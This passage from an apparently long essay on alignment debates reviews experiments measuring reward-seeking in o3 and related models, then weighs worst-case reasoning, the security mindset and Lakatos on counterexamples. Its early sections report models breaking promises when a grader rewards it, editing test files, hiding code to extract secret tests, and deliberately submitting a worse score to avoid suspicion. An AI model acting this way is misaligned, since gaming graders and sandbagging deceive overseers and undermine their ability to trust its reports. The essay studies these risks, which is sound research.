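| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not cause the dishonesty behind the 87%. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise in 91% of trials, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. A reward-seeker can therefore look very honest. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

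Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the list-building style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit them.

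The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. A small gap is hard to interpret because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs, and a more capable model might notice that those beliefs were implanted.

### Pleasing a grader and seizing the reward

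These results don't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In the promise test, the model completed the task and expected a reward for it, so it never had to choose between the two. In the style tests, the code could work whichever style the model used. The closest thing to such a choice is an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study. A user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. This is a single striking case that the researchers picked as an illustration.

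The results count against part of what Turner told Demski. If early, task-focused circuits left no room for reward-focused ones, sensitivity to the grader should have stayed flat or fallen during training, but it rose. Turner could reply that o3 is a pretrained language model, a kind of system the 2022 essay set aside. Pretraining on text about graders and rewards gives such a model concepts of them, which later training can strengthen. This is a fair defence of the essay, but it means the essay offers little reassurance about the systems developers now build.

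Other recent models behave in ways that fit the failure story. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. For Claude Fable 5 there is some causal evidence, since suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

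Outside testers have also caught models cheating. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator METR found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In another case, an early Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

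On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. So they sometimes acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them, and a developer who searched only the written reasoning would undercount these cases.

### Why a trait can spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. These measurements can help explain why failures become more common, which a count of failures can't do, and they let researchers test arguments like the one between Turner and Demski. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with co-authors who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

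*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that one update changes the average level of a trait by

$$\Delta \bar{t} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,t)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt (up to a constant), and the bars mark averages.

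Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate $\bar{w}$ is then 0.51, and the covariance between grader reasoning and success is 0.009. If training multiplies each attempt's probability in proportion to its success, one update raises the share of attempts with grader reasoning by 0.009/0.51, or 1.8 points, to 11.8%, even if nobody rewards that reasoning itself. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about half after 12 updates.

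*Trait Hitchhiking* confirmed the pattern in a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated with failure became rarer, and traits that were absent at the start never appeared. Turner's robot is safe because it starts with no thoughts about the button for training to select. A language model that already sometimes reasons about graders lacks that protection.

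*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that grader reasoning starts out 1,000 times rarer than each task-specific habit, that each update doubles the weight of whatever earned the reward, and that training lasts 12 updates. With a single task, both double 12 times, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. With 12 different tasks and one update on each, every habit doubles only once, while grader reasoning still doubles 12 times. Grader reasoning therefore gains a factor of $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ on each habit and ends up about twice as common as any of them.

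*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is varied enough. Turner mentioned this effect in 2022 but noted that varied training selects just as hard for agents that do the tasks for their own sake. The 12-task example also leaves out general habits, such as trying to do what the user asked, which varied training would also favor.

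If the hypothesis is right, it undermines a standard repair, which is to vary the tasks. Researchers once rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around exposes that mistake, but a reward-seeker does whatever each new grader rewards, so varying the tasks doesn't expose it.

Testing only for reward-seeking may also be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as wanting reward in the current episode and carry different risks. For example, a model might please its graders only to avoid being changed, and the tests on o3 can't distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

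### What a measured rate can settle

In 2022 a builder could still dismiss reward-seeking as a possibility that feedback didn't rule out. Since the experiments on o3, a builder who assumes that training won't make a model's honesty depend on its grader has to explain why their model will differ from a late version of o3. There is no comparable evidence about full wireheading, which is still only a possibility for models like these.

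A low rate of dishonesty is less conclusive. If a model keeps its promise in all of 300 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that it breaks fewer than 1% of such promises, but only for this model and this kind of trial. Someone who had tested only the early version of o3 would have found a gap of 16 points and might have called the problem minor, but the gap grew to 78 points with more of the same training. The rate may also be low because the model behaves well when it thinks a grader is watching.

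Developers would need to know how fast the rate can change as training continues to infer anything about a more capable model, much as gradient descent needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. Frameworks like the one from Apollo Research might eventually supply one. Until then, developers can repeat the measurement during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend. These researchers suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend, though nobody has yet tested whether it works as a warning.

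## Rival standards for rejecting a proposal

Tests like those on o3 can show how often a model breaks its promises, but not how often is too often or what to do about a failure that nobody has observed yet. Christiano's rule is the strictest standard, since one plausible failure story is enough to reject a proposal. Under this rule, the simplex method would have been rejected in 1972, which would have been a mistake. Fiat-Shamir proofs would also have been rejected about twenty years before the 2025 attack, and that attack makes the rejection look wiser now than it would have then.

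### Why assume the worst?

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that people who assume the worst about AI often mix up several reasons for doing so. These reasons call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for the bad case | It would be a strange accident, but the search favours it. Show that there is no bad case, or that the search can't find it. |
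| Most of the possibilities are bad | It isn't far-fetched. We should argue about the real proportions. |
| A solution to the worst case also covers easier cases | It may be unlikely, but a solution will work whatever turns out to be true. |
| Extra work does most good in worlds that are worse than expected | It is unlikely, but this is where we can make the biggest difference. |
| Many unlikely events could each ruin the plan | It probably won't happen, but it is worth ruling out along with the others. |

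Some of these reasons are about what will happen, and others are about what to work on. Cryptographers, for instance, assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private if someone is listening also works when nobody is. A method that fails under that assumption might still be good enough for most people.

The argument about extra work is also weak evidence about whether a proposal would fail. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, $p$, falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research advances. A little extra progress then lowers $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore reduces $p$ about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe should thus prepare for worlds worse than they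 expect, and someone who expects 95% should prepare for better ones. Both can conclude this without learning anything about a particular proposal.

### Who is doing the searching?

Shlegeris wrote the list after noticing that he had confused its first two reasons. Unlike a misaligned AI, which looks for gaps in its developers' defences, training isn't a search for harmful models.

Suppose there are 20 ways for an AI to get a harmful action past its reviewers, and the developers close 19 of them. If the AI wants to cause harm and can find the last one, it is about as dangerous as before. Now suppose 20 of every 1,000 models that training might produce are harmful, and a better training method eliminates 19 of the 20. The chance of getting a harmful model falls from 2% to 0.1%. The remaining harmful model can't do anything unless training happens to produce it.

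This distinction needs two qualifications. Developers train many models, and 500 independent runs with a 0.1% risk each give a 39% chance of at least one harmful model. Training also favours whatever scores well, so harmful models can become more common if they score better than harmless ones. Reward-seeking in o3 grew this way, although nobody was trying to produce it. The relevant frequency is therefore how often harmful models occur after training has selected for high scores.

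Shlegeris's distinction gives sensible results when applied to the earlier cases. We can reasonably keep using the simplex method because the bad cube is rare and nobody is searching for it. But rarity doesn't protect a grader from an agent that searches every plan, because the agent will find the plan that best fools the grader.

### Adding up small risks

Demski's standard depends on how probable the counterexample is. If failure means catastrophe, the standard rules out a plan that fails when ten coins all land tails, but allows one that fails only when a billion coins all land tails, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{301,000,000}$.

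That figure holds only if the coins are fair and independent, which a breaker can dispute even if the arithmetic is correct. If there is a one in a million chance that the mint stamped tails on both sides of every coin, the risk is at least one in a million, no matter how many coins are used.

Demski thinks that people are often right to go with their best guess, but that AI safety needs more rigour because humanity may get only one chance. Similarly, someone with no training who has a day to design a bridge would usually do better to hand over no design than their best guess.

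Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons the data. He doesn't consider this very likely, but he can imagine perhaps 100 scenarios that are about as plausible. If each has an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A hundred independent failure scenarios with a 0.1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one occurs. A breaker who dismissed every scenario below some probability threshold would miss this combined risk, and so would a builder who answered each scenario by pointing to its low probability.

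One software engineer recalled the same problem at a mortgage company whose product relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each service works exactly 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all twelve work at once only 54% of the time. Another commenter pointed out that a disgruntled employee, a software bug or an intern's mistake could also corrupt the data, and that the terrorist is one of the less likely causes.

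The total depends heavily on whether the scenarios are independent. If all 100 had the same cause, and so happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 1% instead of 63%. The individual probabilities are also usually guesses.

Demski's standard works well for a quantilizer, because the designers can calculate how far it could raise a one-in-a-million risk. The standard doesn't settle the case of manipulators in the universal prior, because nobody has calculated the program lengths that their chances depend on.

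### A corner of the map

Turner objected to the builder-breaker game mainly because it makes people treat speculative dangers as established. For example, a breaker might object that an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds might pursue good feedback instead. Researchers then conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning can't work, and devise a complicated scheme to keep the AI from pursuing feedback. The next counterexample makes the scheme more complicated still. After several rounds, they may be considering only a narrow range of contorted solutions, having abandoned the most promising approach in the first round.

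A calculation illustrates Turner's worry. If a breaker raises five independent dangers and each has a 30% chance of being real, the probability that all five are real is only 0.2%. A plan that handles all five would also work if fewer were real, but it may be much worse in other ways than a simple plan that might have worked.

Turner thought researchers should find out which training settings would lead an AI to model its feedback. They could take a network trained to imitate people, locate the concepts that influence its decisions, and see which ones reinforcement learning strengthens. Adding up current probabilities makes sense if developers must choose a plan immediately, but less so if they have time for an experiment that could change those probabilities.

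Demski replied that testing is a legitimate move in the game. If the breaker uncovers an assumption that an experiment can check, the builder can respond by running the experiment. Demski also compared the game to exploring a map, where a region that looked bad early on deserves another visit once the alternatives look worse. Turner accepted much of this and said the objection was to the game as Turner remembered people usually playing it.

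They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because it is hard to learn what lies beyond the next hill by checking only this side of it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a historical example. In the eighteenth century, Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Steam pumps had never needed brakes, so years of careful tests on them would not have revealed the problem.

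The experiments on o3 support both views. They answered a question that Turner and Demski could discuss only in theory, but tests on the early version alone would have revealed little about how the later one would behave. Experiments are much less useful against a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because no tester can supply those factors.

### The security mindset

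People who defend worst-case thinking often appeal to computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants. A friend was surprised that the company would mail live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would mail them to any address written on the card.

Yudkowsky took up the phrase in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In its example, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, and $10^{100}$ of the about $10^{2,400}$ possible inputs make it misbehave. Someone testing a billion random inputs a second shouldn't expect to see a failure before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct an input that causes one. Yudkowsky adds that malice isn't essential, as in other cases of adversarial selection.

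Most programmers can imagine attacks and block them one at a time, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer, then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven. But the keys don't fail independently, because a bug that lets a thief read the whole disk exposes all seven. If there is a 1% chance of such a bug, the risk of losing all the keys is at least 1%, rather than the one in ten million it would be if each had an independent 10% chance of being stolen. The extra code for hiding keys also makes such a bug more likely.

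The better solution is to store only a hash of each password. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still doesn't have a password to type. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, although protecting the file is still sensible in case the hash turns out to be weak.

Applied to alignment proposals, this means being suspicious of any plan whose safety depends on an assumption that a better design wouldn't need. Suppose developers leave an AI to improve itself overnight. Yudkowsky would rather have it measure its own progress and suspend itself after a set amount until a person has checked the results than have the developers argue about whether it might become dangerously capable before morning. The plan's safety would then depend on the measurement and suspension working,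 rather than on how fast an AI can improve.

This is hard to apply to something new. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, says that a smart but ordinary paranoid might manage a very simple internet-connected system by looking up the usual defences and using well-tested software. The designer of a very novel system has no such practices to look up.

Some readers doubted that the security mindset is a separate skill and not just more paranoia. Another reader defended it, arguing that it requires realistic probabilities, not assuming the worst, and that those probabilities must account for the possibility that somebody is looking for the rare case. On that reading, which seems the most useful one, Yudkowsky and Demski agree more than they appear to.

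Trust-region methods show the security mindset at its best, because they reject a step that makes things worse and so don't need to assume that the linear approximation was good. But removing an assumption can also introduce weaknesses, as some designers did when they removed the random oracle assumption from protocols that didn't have those weaknesses before. Yudkowsky himself says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

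### Can anything pass?

A standard that every proposal fails can't help anyone choose between proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, whose doctoral thesis was on robust learning, commented under Shlegeris's post that he expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. For example, he thought nobody could make a language model fully robust to adversarial inputs with the techniques then available, though he was still excited about Redwood Research's attempt because he expected people to learn from it. He was more optimistic that assumptions grounded in experiments would hold all the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks).

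The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning is a formal version of this worry. It states that, on average across all possible patterns, no learning method predicts unseen data better than any other. A breaker who may choose any pattern can therefore defeat every method.

One reply is to choose a goal that we can reach even in the worst case. Suppose an adversary picks the outcomes of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and we can consult ten forecasters. A standard method guarantees that we will make, on average, at most about 107 more mistakes than whichever forecaster turns out to be best. It can't guarantee good predictions, because all ten may be wrong. Nobody knows whether we can similarly guarantee that an AI never deliberately harms people, or whether that goal is as unreachable as perfect prediction.

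ARC's work supports Steinhardt's position, because explaining every trained network was probably impossible and ARC made progress on a narrower claim. Doubly-efficient debate counts against his position, at least in theory, because the honest player wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

### Closing one loophole at a time

Introductions to AI risk often include a builder-breaker game. A newcomer proposes a goal for an AI, such as making paperclips without displeasing anyone, and an expert describes how the AI could drug everyone into contentment. The newcomer forbids drugs, the expert finds another loophole, and after a few rounds they agree that the exercise is hopeless.

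That conclusion also requires that the chance of disaster stay high however many constraints people add. If the chance falls from 99% for the original goal to 90% after one repair and 80% after the next, adding constraints looks more like debugging. Suppose an AI must make at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any deaths. Someone can probably still find a loophole, but it is much harder to take over the world under a ban on causing deaths than without one.

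This seems to conflict with Shlegeris's view that closing some of an AI's options achieves little, but how much it achieves depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose three loopholes take skill levels of 5, 7 and 9 to use. Closing the easiest one stops an AI with a skill of 6, but not one with a skill of 10, which can use either of the others. Partial repairs can therefore make an early system much safer without making its successors safe. Shlegeris allows for this when he says a critic could answer him by showing that the bad actions are too hard to find.

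Constraints also limit what an AI can do. An AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning, and its developers may lose to competitors whose AIs are less constrained. The argument is also about which goal to write down, so it doesn't help if training produces an AI with a different goal.

Adding white lines closed one loophole in the robot-hand experiment, which was enough to keep the method useful. But when Dantzig removed vinegar from his diet program, it chose bouillon cubes instead, because it could always exploit another gap.

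### What to do with a monster

Mathematicians have had a similar argument about counterexamples for much longer. Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retells one as a discussion in an imaginary classroom. The class has a conjecture about polyhedra, solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$:

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so the formula holds. To prove it, the teacher first imagines the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole fully enclosed inside it. This solid has twice as many vertices, edges and faces, so the total is 4.

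One pupil, Gamma, wants to give up the conjecture at once. The teacher refuses because the proof may still have revealed something worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that this departed from Karl Popper's view that a refuted conjecture should be rejected outright.

Delta rejects the counterexample instead. He now defines a polyhedron as a single connected surface, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. He changes the definition again when the others produce two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along an edge, and again when they produce a picture frame, for which the total is 0. A pupil suggests sarcastically that he should define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". The conjecture survives each counterexample but covers fewer solids each time, and Delta insists that he meant the same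 thing all along.

Beta more honestly accepts that the counterexamples are polyhedra and lists them as exceptions, so the formula covers all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". The teacher asks how he can know that the list is complete. Beta then restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. This may be safer, but Lakatos has the teacher object that it could exclude too much. For example, an L-shaped block isn't convex, but it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, so the formula holds.

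Neither approach makes use of the proof. Nobody can stretch the hollow cube flat after cutting out one face, so the proof's first step fails, and this is why the formula fails too. If we limit the theorem to solids that pass this step, we exclude the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the picture frame but keep the L-shaped block. Because this condition explains why the formula fails for the exceptions, it can also exclude others that nobody has thought of.

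In alignment, a defender of human oversight would be barring monsters if they said that an overseer who was fooled had never been competent. To add the condition that the counterexample reveals, they would have to say what an overseer needs to avoid being fooled, in terms that someone could check before the AI's plan goes ahead.

Prover-estimator debate similarly requires stable arguments, a condition that came from working out how a dishonest player could exploit small errors in many subclaims. Polyhedra's rule that programs must be simpler than the hash function also came from understanding the attack. But if Arnon and Yogev are right that the rule excludes most of the programs people want to check, it is closer to Beta's retreat to convex solids.
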